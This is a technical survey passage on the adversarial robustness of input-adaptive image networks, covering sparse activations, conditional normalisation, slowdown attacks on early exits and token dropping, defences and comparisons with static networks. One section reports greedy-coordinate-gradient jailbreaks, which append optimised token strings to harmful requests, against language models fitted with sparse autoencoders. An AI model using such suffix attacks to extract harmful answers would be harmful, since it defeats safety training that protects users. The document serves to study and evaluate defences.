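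## Activations switched off or rescaled per input

A mixture of experts switches whole blocks of weights on and off. A layer can also adapt unit by unit, passing on only some of its activations (the numbers its units output for a given image) or rescaling them to suit the image. Most such methods add few or no parameters, so the obvious static baseline is the same network with ordinary activations.

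### Keeping only the largest activations

Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the layer's size.

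This example uses a layer with five units and k = 2. The last two columns give the weighted sum that reaches one unit in the next layer.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Sum, k = 2 | Sum, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | | |
| Values before | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 1.94 | 0.64 |
| Values after | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.66 | 0.54 |

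When two values move by 0.02, unit 4 replaces unit 3 in the active set and the sum jumps from 1.94 to −0.66. With ReLU, the sum changes by 0.10. A top-k router produces a similar jump when two experts tie, but a layer with thousands of units has far more near-ties than a router with a few experts.

Xiao and colleagues doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples without losing accuracy, so they used these jumps to try to make the examples hard to find. They proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a small change in the direction of the input almost certainly changes the active set. The wider the layer, the smaller the change needed. The gradient at any point therefore describes the loss only very close to that point. They argued that training still works because different training images activate nearly separate sets of units in a wide layer, so an update for one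 image barely affects the others. They also expected BPDA to fail, since the attacker would have to approximate every layer and the errors would accumulate.

Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 seemed to support this. Robust accuracy here is the lowest accuracy across five attacks, with k set to a tenth of the layer's size.

| Training | ReLU, standard | ReLU, robust | k winners, standard | k winners, robust |
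|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |

Four of the five attacks used gradients, and the fifth transferred perturbations from a different network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls that transfer test weak, partly because the attacker could not query the defended network or use its full training set.

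Tramèr and colleagues began their re-test by running PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the difference between the correct class's score and its nearest rival's as the input moved in a random direction. The difference stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there and jumped again, all within a 0.1 percent change in the input.

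An attacker can get past such a surface by looking at it from further away. Suppose the loss slopes down by 0.1 along each step of a staircase and then jumps up by 0.3. The gradient is negative wherever it exists, so PGD goes the wrong way, but comparing the loss several steps to the left and to the right shows that it rises overall. Tramèr and colleagues did this in all 3,072 dimensions at once, using 20,000 random points around the image for each of 100 attack steps. (They describe the method as finite differences, which compare loss values. The formula they print averages gradients instead, which would miss the jumps, so it is probably a slip.)

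The attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent for the network trained on clean images and to 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training with ReLU had kept 43.6 percent in the original tests, so the new activation function removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. The likely cause is that the attack used in training was too weak to find real adversarial examples, which is also why thermometer encoding failed. AutoAttack had left 18.50 percent accuracy on a network of this type, revealing most of the weakness but not all.

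The successful attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per image, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a network is not more robust than another just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

### Pruning activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning makes the choice by lottery, and it works on a network that somebody has already trained. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, give unit j, with activation h_j, the probability

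$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k|h_k|}$$

The method draws r units with replacement, using these probabilities, and zeroes every unit it never drew. It divides each kept activation by the unit's chance of being drawn at least once, 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, so that the average activation stays the same. With activations of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and five draws, these chances are 92, 83, 67, 41 and 0 percent. If the unit with activation 1 is kept, its output becomes 1/0.41 = 2.44.

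Dhillon and colleagues justify random pruning with game theory, much as NEED later justified choosing exits at random. They tested a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 against an attack that changed pixels one brightness level at a time. They computed the attack on both the pruned network, averaging ten random draws per step, and the unpruned network.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Pruned network, direct attack | Pruned network, transferred attack |
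|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At the largest budget, an attacker who ignored the defence lowered accuracy by 26 points more than one who attacked it directly. Dhillon and colleagues explained that direct attacks on the pruned network are noisier and need more computation. The gap is a reason to distrust the 76.7 percent, since a white-box attacker can always use a perturbation computed without the defence.

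Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also averaged ten draws per step when they re-tested the method in *Obfuscated Gradients*. Two other things changed. Their attacks ran for at least 100 steps, whereas the original one took about four at the largest budget, and they repaired a numerical fault that made gradients explode when the method divided by a number close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9 percent at a budget of 0.015, just under 4/255, and to 0 percent at 8/255. Even when they required the network to be wrong on ten runs out of ten, fewer than 10 percent of images survived at 8/255. (They write that Dhillon and colleagues had tried only single-step attacks, which overlooks the multi-step test above.)

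### Random winners in small groups

Each layer of a stochastic local winner-takes-all network consists of small blocks of units. In each block, one randomly drawn winner passes on its output while the other units output zero. A softmax over the block's outputs gives each unit's probability of winning, so in a block of two with outputs 1 and 0, the first unit wins 73 percent of the time. In a convolutional layer, each block draws a separate winner at every position. A layer with 80 blocks that covers a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image at full resolution therefore makes 80 × 1,024 = 81,920 random choices.

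Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, first tested such networks as a defence without adversarial training. They combined the networks with error-correcting output codes, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken in its original form. On handwritten digits, one of their networks without the codes was 99.2 percent accurate on clean images, 93.5 percent under PGD and 100 percent under another attack. The second attack was hardly a test, because accuracy was higher under it than on clean images.

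The more striking results come from Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, who added adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they compared their units with ReLU in the same wide residual network, WideResNet-34-10:

| Test | ReLU | Random winners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 85.41% | 92.26% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.78% | 84.30% |
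| AutoAttack | – | 82.60% |
| Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, 20 draws averaged | – | 79.00% |

The best competing defence in the comparison kept 65.88 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and it used extra training data. Changing the activation function would thus have added 7 points of standard accuracy and 29 points of robust accuracy with no extra data.

I find the claim hard to believe on this evidence, because the tests behind it did not include a thorough adaptive attack on these networks.

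Panousis and colleagues adapted their attack to the defence only by averaging over 20 draws. Attacking "Ensemble everything everywhere" took about a hundred draws, even though that defence has far fewer random choices than the 80,000 in a layer of their network. During training, they replace each draw with a soft blend of the units so that gradients can pass through, and an attacker could use the same blend on the backward pass. They report no such attack, no perturbations transferred from a ReLU network and no test with the long-range loss comparisons that broke k-winners-take-all. Until someone runs these tests, 79 percent is a loose upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

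Sparsity can make gradient attacks less reliable even when it wasn't designed as a defence. In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, Luu and Luu (2026) studied spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Without adversarial training, one network kept 40.55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255. They then replaced max pooling, which sends a gradient only to the largest value in each patch, with average pooling, which sends one to every value. Standard accuracy rose by about 2 points and accuracy under PGD fell by 7 to 9. They interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but concede that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results. Gradient obfuscation would produce this pattern, because denser gradients give PGD more information.

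### MeanSparse

*MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), starts from a network that is already robust and removes small variations from its activations. For an activation a in a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, the rule is

$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu, & |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where α sets the width of the band. With μ = 2.0, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. A perturbation that moves an activation from 2.02 to 2.08 then has no effect, but one that moves it from 2.08 to 2.12 changes the output by 0.12, three times as much as without the rule.

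Amini and colleagues added the rule to the strongest CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench and reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. But the rule's gradient is zero inside the band, which blocks some of the gradients that AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks use. BPDA avoids this problem by treating the rule as if it changed nothing on the backward pass. RobustBench lists an accuracy of about 73 percent under Auto-PGD with BPDA, which eliminates the gain.

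### Rescaling instead of switching off

Conditional normalisation avoids hard choices altogether. Ordinary normalisation layers standardise each channel and then apply a scale and a shift that are the same for every image. In Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein's *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020), a small three-layer network computes them from z, the image's own features at that point in the network:

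$$x'_c=\nu_c(z)\,x_c+\mu_c(z)$$

Here x_c is an activation in channel c, ν is the scale and μ is the shift. The output changes continuously, so PGD gets a usable gradient through the adaptive part, and its results are more reliable here than for the methods above.

Xu and colleagues (not the group behind AIMER) put this module in three places in a wide residual network, which increased its parameters from 5.85 to 6.05 million, or about 3 percent. All of them are active for every image. The table compares adversarially trained networks with and without the module:

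| Network and training | Standard, static | Standard, adaptive | PGD-20, static | PGD-20, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 80.60% | 80.99% | 46.88% | 48.09% |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.44% | 84.79% | 53.74% | 54.98% |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-100 | 55.93% | 57.26% | 24.86% | 25.86% |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 84.03% | 84.39% | 50.23% | 50.93% |

The gains in robust accuracy are between 0.7 and 1.2 points. These are small compared with the sampling error of about half a point in each accuracy figure, but all four are positive and none comes with lower standard accuracy. With 100 steps of PGD, the first comparison was almost unchanged, at 46.67 and 47.87 percent. Xu and colleagues tested only PGD attacks, so AutoAttack might still narrow the gap.

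Xu and colleagues also claim that the adaptive network beats a static one with 50 percent more parameters. The larger static network, with 9.13 million parameters, kept 45.99 percent accuracy under PGD. However, they started the smaller static network in the table from weights trained on clean images, which alone had raised its robust accuracy by 1.78 points. They list the larger network without this initialization. If it had gained as much, it would have reached 47.77 percent, only 0.3 points behind the adaptive network. The module still seems to improve robustness efficiently for the few parameters it adds.

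### Sparse autoencoders in language models

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to text rather than images. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers train them to interpret language models, but Saiyed and colleagues inserted one into a running model, so that all later layers received the rewritten activations. They did not change the model's own weights.

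The attacks are different too. An attacker appends a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) to a harmful request and optimises the string until the model complies. The attack in the results below, greedy coordinate gradient, uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. It succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, so these figures aren't comparable with robust accuracy on images.

Saiyed and colleagues varied sparsity in Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, by choosing autoencoders that use different numbers of features at a time. The percentages are the attacks' success rates:

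| Average number of active features | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings from the plain model, used on the protected one | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Strings from the protected model, used on the plain one | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

Attacks transferred from the plain model succeed less often as the autoencoder gets sparser. A LLaMA model showed the same trend, though its success rates ranged only from 0.5 to 2.3 percent. But both rows come from transferred attacks, and a sparser autoencoder distorts the activations more, which makes the protected model less like the plain one. Transfer should therefore get harder even if the protected model is no more robust. The second row supports this explanation, because attacks transferred in the opposite direction also mostly succeed less often as the autoencoder gets sparser.

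Elsewhere in the study, Saiyed and colleagues did optimise strings directly through the autoencoder, with 500 steps per attack. Comparing these with transferred strings shows how much weaker the transfer test is:

| Model | Plain model, direct attack | Protected model, transferred attack | Protected model, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
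| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| Overall | 59.4% | 17.5% | 23.2% |

Direct attacks succeeded about a third more often than transferred ones overall, and four times as often on Gemma 9B, the model in the sparsity table.

Even the direct attacks were probably too weak. On both LLaMA models they did worse than the transferred strings, and on the protected LLaMA 8B they did worse than the bare request, which got a harmful answer 26.1 percent of the time. Gradient masking could still explain the results. Saiyed and colleagues rule it out because gradients flow freely through the autoencoder, but gradients also exist almost everywhere in a k-winners-take-all network, where they are useless to PGD. In a smaller test of 50 requests, strings optimised on the protected LLaMA 8B succeeded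 against the plain model 24 percent of the time, and tripling the number of steps raised this to 64 percent, so 500 steps were not enough for the attack to converge.

The stronger of the two attacks on each protected model succeeds about 27 percent of the time on average, less than half the rate on the plain models, so some of the protection may be real. It is still unclear whether more sparsity would increase that protection, because Saiyed and colleagues varied sparsity only under transferred attacks.

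## Attacks on the computation an adaptive network saves

The attacks described so far all target the network's answer. An attacker can also alter an image so that an input-adaptive network does more computation on it, sometimes without changing the label. Static networks are immune because they do the same amount of computation for every image. Mixtures that run a fixed number of experts per token are also immune, except to attempts to overload one expert, which barely worked on V-MoE.

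### Slower instead of wrong

Let C(x) be the cost of running the network on image x, measured in FLOPs, energy or time. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, give the attacker's objective for one image. Averaged over many images, it becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[C(x+\delta)\big]$$

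The attacker can compute a new perturbation δ for each image or reuse one for all of them. An ordinary adversarial attack has the same limit on δ but maximises the classification loss. A slowdown attacker can add a term to the objective to preserve the original label, so that checking only the predictions does not reveal the attack.

Most studies report how much of the saving an attack removes:

$$\frac{C_{\text{attack}}-C_{\text{clean}}}{C_{\text{full}}-C_{\text{clean}}}$$

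The percentage of the saving that an attack removes does not measure how much the attack increases computation, which also depends on how much the network was saving. In one experiment in *SlowFormer*, by Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues, a small network used 0.11 billion operations per CIFAR-10 image instead of 1.26 billion. The attack raised this to 0.58 billion, which removed only 41 percent of the saving but was about five times as many operations per image. If a network saves only a fifth of its full computation, removing the entire saving increases its computation by a quarter.

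With early exits, the two kinds of attack pull in opposite directions. An attack on the answer tends to make the exits confidently wrong, and a confident exit stops the computation. Hong and colleagues measured this with a score they call efficacy, which is roughly the average share of the full cost that the network saves. DeepSloth, their slowdown attack, pushes every early exit towards rating all classes equally likely. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255):

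| Attack | VGG-16, efficacy | VGG-16, accuracy | MobileNet, efficacy | MobileNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 89% | 0.83 | 87% |
| PGD, average over exits | 0.85 | 10% | 0.93 | 3% |
| PGD, max-average | 0.81 | 27% | 0.89 | 12% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% | 0.01 | 12% |

A PGD attack on all the exits made both networks faster. DeepSloth removed almost all of the saving, raising the VGG-16's average computation from about 23 to 99 percent of the full network's. Testing robust accuracy therefore provides little information about how well a network resists slowdown.

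### Forcing layers and channels to run

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) was the first attack of this kind. It uses the gates' intermediate outputs as a stand-in for energy use and changes the image to raise them. Hard gates offer little protection because the attacker can follow the gradient of the soft value G(x) until it exceeds its threshold.

Haque and colleagues report that the ILFO attack removed up to 100 percent of the saving in computation. Pan and colleagues compared ILFO with their own attack, GradMDM, and found that ILFO usually removed less of the saving. The table gives the share that each attack removed. SkipNet skips layers, SACT can stop early within each group of blocks, and ManiDP switches off channels.

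| Network | ILFO, ImageNet | GradMDM, ImageNet | ILFO, CIFAR-10 | GradMDM, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | 81.4% | 99.3% | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| SkipNet, gates trained by reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 73.4% | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| SACT | 91.1% | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| ManiDP | 85.6% | 99.3% | 80.3% | 99.0% |

GradMDM makes two changes to ILFO's approach. ILFO pushes all the closed gates equally hard and may leave several just short of their thresholds. GradMDM raises each gate's value to the fourth power in its loss, which concentrates the effort on gates that are nearly open. If two closed gates have values of 0.45 and 0.20, it pushes the first about 11 times as hard. It also stops new gates from opening at the expense of old ones. If g_C is the gradient step that opens closed gates and g_F is the direction that keeps open gates open, GradMDM checks whether the two conflict. If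 they do, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_C' = g_C-\frac{\langle g_C,g_F\rangle}{\|g_F\|^2}\,g_F$$

On ImageNet, GradMDM alone reduced SkipNet's accuracy from 77.5 to 36.2 percent. When a classification term was added to the attack, accuracy stayed at 77.5 percent and the attack still removed 99.3 percent of SkipNet's computational saving.

The perturbations were typically about a third of one brightness level in size, whereas attacks on the network's answer are usually limited to eight levels. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the image would round much of the perturbation away. The attacker may therefore need to alter the network's input values instead of the file.

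GradMDM also transferred between networks to some extent. Perturbations computed on the ordinary SkipNet removed 42.5 percent of the computational saving on the version trained by reinforcement learning. They removed 93.7 percent on ManiDP, although ManiDP adapts its width and SkipNet adapts its depth. Perturbations computed on the reinforcement-learning version removed 53.1 percent of the saving on the ordinary SkipNet.

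### Forcing images past the early exits

DeepSloth reduced accuracy as a side effect, but Hong and colleagues could control this. When they pushed the exits' outputs towards a nearly even distribution that slightly favoured the correct class, the VGG-16 kept 81 percent accuracy and its efficacy fell to 0.02.

DeepSloth does more damage when a network is split between a small device and a distant server. Hong and colleagues placed MSDNet up to its first exit on the device. The device sent 5 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images to the server, but 96 percent of attacked ones. The average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds, nearly all of it transmission time. On Tiny ImageNet, where the device already sent 67 percent of clean images, the delay rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds.

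Transfer was weaker than the direct attack. Perturbations computed on MSDNet lowered the VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, while those computed on the VGG-16 hardly affected MSDNet (0.89 to 0.87). An attacker who knew the VGG-16's architecture but had only a tenth of its training data reduced its efficacy to 0.66. The perturbations computed on MSDNet also worked on a SkipNet, which has no exits, reducing its saving from about 50 to 32 percent of the full network's computation and its accuracy from about 94 to 37 percent. One perturbation reused for every image was much less effective than a separate one for each, and lowered efficacy by 0.03 to 0.21 in most settings tested.

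### Keeping tokens that a transformer would drop

Some vision transformers save computation by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. In A-ViT, each token gets a score in every block, and the network drops the token when its total reaches a threshold just below 1. A token that scores 0.25 per block is dropped after four blocks. If an attacker lowers that score to 0.08, the total after all 12 blocks is 0.96 and the token stays to the end. ATS samples tokens according to how much attention they receive, so the attacker tries to spread the attention evenly. AdaViT trains a small decision network in each block, and the attacker pushes its outputs towards "keep".

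Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked all three with a separate perturbation for each ImageNet image. Navaneet and colleagues instead trained one square patch that covers 8 percent of the image and works on any photograph. In both studies, the full network needs 4.6 billion operations per image:

| Method | Operations, clean | Operations, DeSparsify | Increase | Saving removed, DeSparsify | Saving removed, SlowFormer |
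|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.57 billion | 4.60 billion | 29% | 100% | 99% |
| ATS | 3.09 billion | 4.20 billion | 36% | 74% | 60% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 billion | 3.27 billion | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. A-ViT lost all its saving, but that saving was the smallest, while AdaViT kept more than half of its saving but had the largest relative increase. AdaViT's gates account for only part of its resistance, because three of its 12 blocks used no tokens even on clean images and the attack couldn't reactivate them.

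The attack by Yehezkel and colleagues removed 74 percent of the operations saved by ATS, though their introduction gives this figure as the increase in operations. Their reported 72 percent increase in energy use is hard to trust. When they doubled the budget, the number of operations rose further but energy use rose by only 25 percent, and on a smaller network random noise alone raised measured energy use by 53 percent. The available code for A-ViT and AdaViT sets dropped tokens to zero instead of removing them, so for these two the saving and its loss appear only in the operation counts.

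With a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, DeSparsify changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less. At 8/255, it removed 54 percent of the computational saving on ATS, 39 percent on AdaViT and 86 percent on A-ViT, and accuracy fell by one to five points. The attack added the most computation on easy images. On ATS, images that normally needed 2.7 billion operations needed 4.2 billion under attack, while those that normally needed 3.3 billion needed only 3.9 billion.

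SlowFormer's patch reduced accuracy to below 5 percent on all three methods, which would soon reveal the attack. A patch optimised with an extra term to preserve the labels left a smaller A-ViT with 68.5 percent accuracy, down from 71.4, and removed 92 percent of the computational saving. The patch is easy to see, but an attacker could in principle put it in front of a camera without access to the image data.

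SlowFormer's patch works across images but not across models. DeSparsify's perturbations also transfer poorly, removing only 9 to 14 percent of the saving on average when Yehezkel and colleagues moved them to a different transformer with the same dropping method. A single perturbation trained against all three dropping methods at once removed 38 to 93 percent.

### Newer targets

The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes SAME, which attacks early exits in language transformers. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies this kind of attack to spiking networks, whose energy use depends on how many pulses their units send. On recordings of hand gestures, one reusable perturbation added an estimated 808 microjoules per input. A device that classifies one gesture per second around the clock would use about 7 extra watt-hours a year, less than half the capacity of a large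 phone battery.

Language models that reason at length are more exposed to these attacks than adaptive image classifiers. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* mentions a report of one harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. An adaptive image classifier can at worst run all of its layers and gates once per image, so the extra computation an attack can cause has a fixed limit.

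### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training against misclassification helps a little. Hong and colleagues took an adversarially trained VGG-16, added exits and trained those in several ways, including with the average attack of Hu and colleagues:

| Training of the exits | Efficacy, clean | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Standard accuracy | Accuracy, average PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training at all | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 10% |
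| Average PGD | 0.53 | 0.32 | 72% | 35% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 14% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 | 0.33 | 73% | 23% |

Training the exits on average PGD preserved some of the saving under attack, but it reduced standard accuracy by 17 points and the saving on clean images by almost a third. Training them on DeepSloth images kept nearly all of the clean saving but lost most of the robustness to misclassification. Training on both kinds of image was hardly better against slowdown than training on PGD alone. A defender who wants both correct answers under attack and low computation has to compromise on both.

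On SkipNet with reinforcement learning, GradMDM removed 73.4 percent of the saving without a defence, 39.2 percent with adversarial training, 43.8 percent with JPEG compression and 49.0 percent with image smoothing. Pan and colleagues don't report how these defences affected accuracy or the computation on clean images, and the experiments in the previous table suggest that both may have worsened.

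Navaneet and colleagues trained an A-ViT on images carrying adversarial patches from a growing collection. A new patch then removed 34 percent of the network's computational saving, compared with 100 percent without this training. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.7 to 65.8 percent. They tested only patches, so the defence may fail against perturbations spread over the whole image.

A hard cap limits computation whatever the attacker does. Yehezkel and colleagues capped the number of tokens in each block at the average for clean images, and dropped the lowest-ranked tokens when an image exceeded the cap. Operations under attack fell from 4.20 to 3.17 billion on ATS and from 3.27 to 2.36 billion on AdaViT, close to the clean figures. On A-ViT they fell only from 4.60 to 3.95 billion, although a cap at the average should have held them to about 3.57 billion, so the cap may not have applied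 everywhere. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall, but dropping the excess tokens at random lowered it by about one point.

A cap on computation lowers accuracy on hard images, which are the reason for letting computation vary. Average accuracy can hide this, and the published results don't separate hard images from easy ones or give accuracy on attacked images under the cap. An attacker might also make useless tokens rank high enough to displace useful ones.

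A cruder cap stops the computation when it exceeds a limit on time or energy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that this prevents overload but causes errors, so the attacker still denies the user an answer. Early-exit networks can avoid these errors by returning the answer from the last exit they reached, although this loses some accuracy.

Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose images pass the early exits unusually often, but that would also flag honest users with difficult images. Navaneet and colleagues point out that static compression, such as pruning, removes the vulnerability, but it also gives up the extra saving on easy images. Goyal and colleagues found no comprehensive defence made specifically against DeSparsify or SlowFormer.

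### How much capacity an operator needs

Suppose an adaptive network uses 60 percent of its full cost on average, and an attacker who controls 10 percent of the traffic forces full cost on every image. The new average is

$$0.9\times 60\% + 0.1\times 100\% = 64\%$$

The operator's computing bill rises by about 7 percent, but the network is still much cheaper to run than it would be if it did the full computation for every input.

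The attack can also exceed the operator's capacity. At 1,000 images per second, normal traffic needs the equivalent of 600 full runs per second, and the attack raises this to 640. An operator with 10 percent spare capacity can handle 660, which is enough until the attacker controls more than 15 percent of the traffic. At 25 percent, demand is 700 full runs per second and the backlog grows by 40 every second. After a minute, a new image waits about 3.6 seconds. Limiting the number of requests wouldn't help, because the attacker sends no more images than before.

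To guarantee that no attack causes a backlog, the operator needs enough hardware for all 1,000 full runs. That is 67 percent more than normal traffic requires and as much as a non-adaptive network would need, so adapting saves energy on most days but no hardware. If computation per image is capped at 80 percent of a full run, the average under the 10 percent attack is at most 62 percent, and the operator needs hardware for 800 full runs. However, normal images that need more than 80 percent then get less computation than the network would otherwise use.

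The average matters even less for a device that must finish each image by a deadline, such as a car's camera, because it has to be fast enough for the slowest image. The gates add to that time. Yehezkel and colleagues measured 10.9 milliseconds per image for the transformer without token dropping, 12.8 with ATS on clean images and 13.8 with ATS under attack. ATS reduced the number of operations by a third but made the network slower even on clean images.

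## Standard accuracy and compute against static networks of equal size

An adaptive network loses part of its advantage if it needs hardware sized for the worst case. How much remains depends on how well a static network performs with the same compute. Most of the adaptive networks above were compared with static networks trained with PGD or TRADES, methods from 2017 and 2019, and static networks have improved a great deal since then.

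### What static networks achieve now

The table shows some strong static networks for CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The WideResNets and the ResNet-18 were on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. The two vision transformers, which were not, come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

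| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
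| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | none | 85.71% | 52.48% |

Much of the progress comes from the extra training images listed in the third column. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers train a diffusion model (an image generator) on them and use it to produce millions more. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with and without such images. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85 percent with the original images alone and 73.77 percent when nine tenths of the training images were generated.

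According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet is 62.12 percent, achieved by Swin-L, a large transformer, with the MeanSparse rule added. Its standard accuracy is 78.80 percent. The AutoAttack score is probably too high, because a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's scores on CIFAR-10 by two to three points and one of its scores on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard from 44.78 to 42.25 percent.

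Adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of identical architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The true loss may be larger, because many of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained with generated images and the ordinary ones were not.

Few adaptive networks appear on the leaderboard, partly because its rules exclude random defences and optimisation loops. SODEF, the neural ODE with stable resting points, is listed there as an addition to a WideResNet-70-16. Its robust accuracy was 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, but perturbations transferred from the underlying static network reduced that to 64.20 percent. The static network alone keeps 66.56 percent, so adding SODEF lowered robust accuracy by at least 2.4 points, while raising standard accuracy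 by 1.5 points.

### Smaller static networks, trained for longer

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how large a robust network should be. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss under attack with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

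where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other symbols are constants. (In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.) The first term is the loss from having too small a network, the second is the loss from having too little data, and E remains however large both become. Training computation is proportional to N times D. With good generated images, the cheapest way to lower the loss is to increase both at about the same rate, so four times the computation should go into a network twice as large and twice as many images.

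By this standard, the previous record holder, the WideResNet-70-16 in the table, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train the WideResNet-82-8, which has less than a third as many parameters. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher, and it needed about 70 percent fewer operations per image. The RDI-Net with early exits gained about one point and saved 27 percent. The smaller WideResNet also had more and better generated images, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size. But the fitted formula also supports using a smaller network, since a network of half the optimal size needs only about 10 percent more training computation to reach the same loss.

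The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and they misclassified many of them too. Their average accuracy was 90.46 percent, counting all the other images as correct. Some of the perturbed images look like another class, so no network can close the last few points of the gap to 100 percent.

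### How a one-point gain disappears

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) is a good example, although its networks are all static. Its method adds a loss term that makes the classifier's features resemble those inside a diffusion model. The paper also reports results for IKL, a modified TRADES penalty. The table shows how many points of AutoAttack accuracy each method adds on CIFAR-10.

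| Network | Generated images | Baseline | Gain from IKL | Gain from diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 1.88 | 2.44 |
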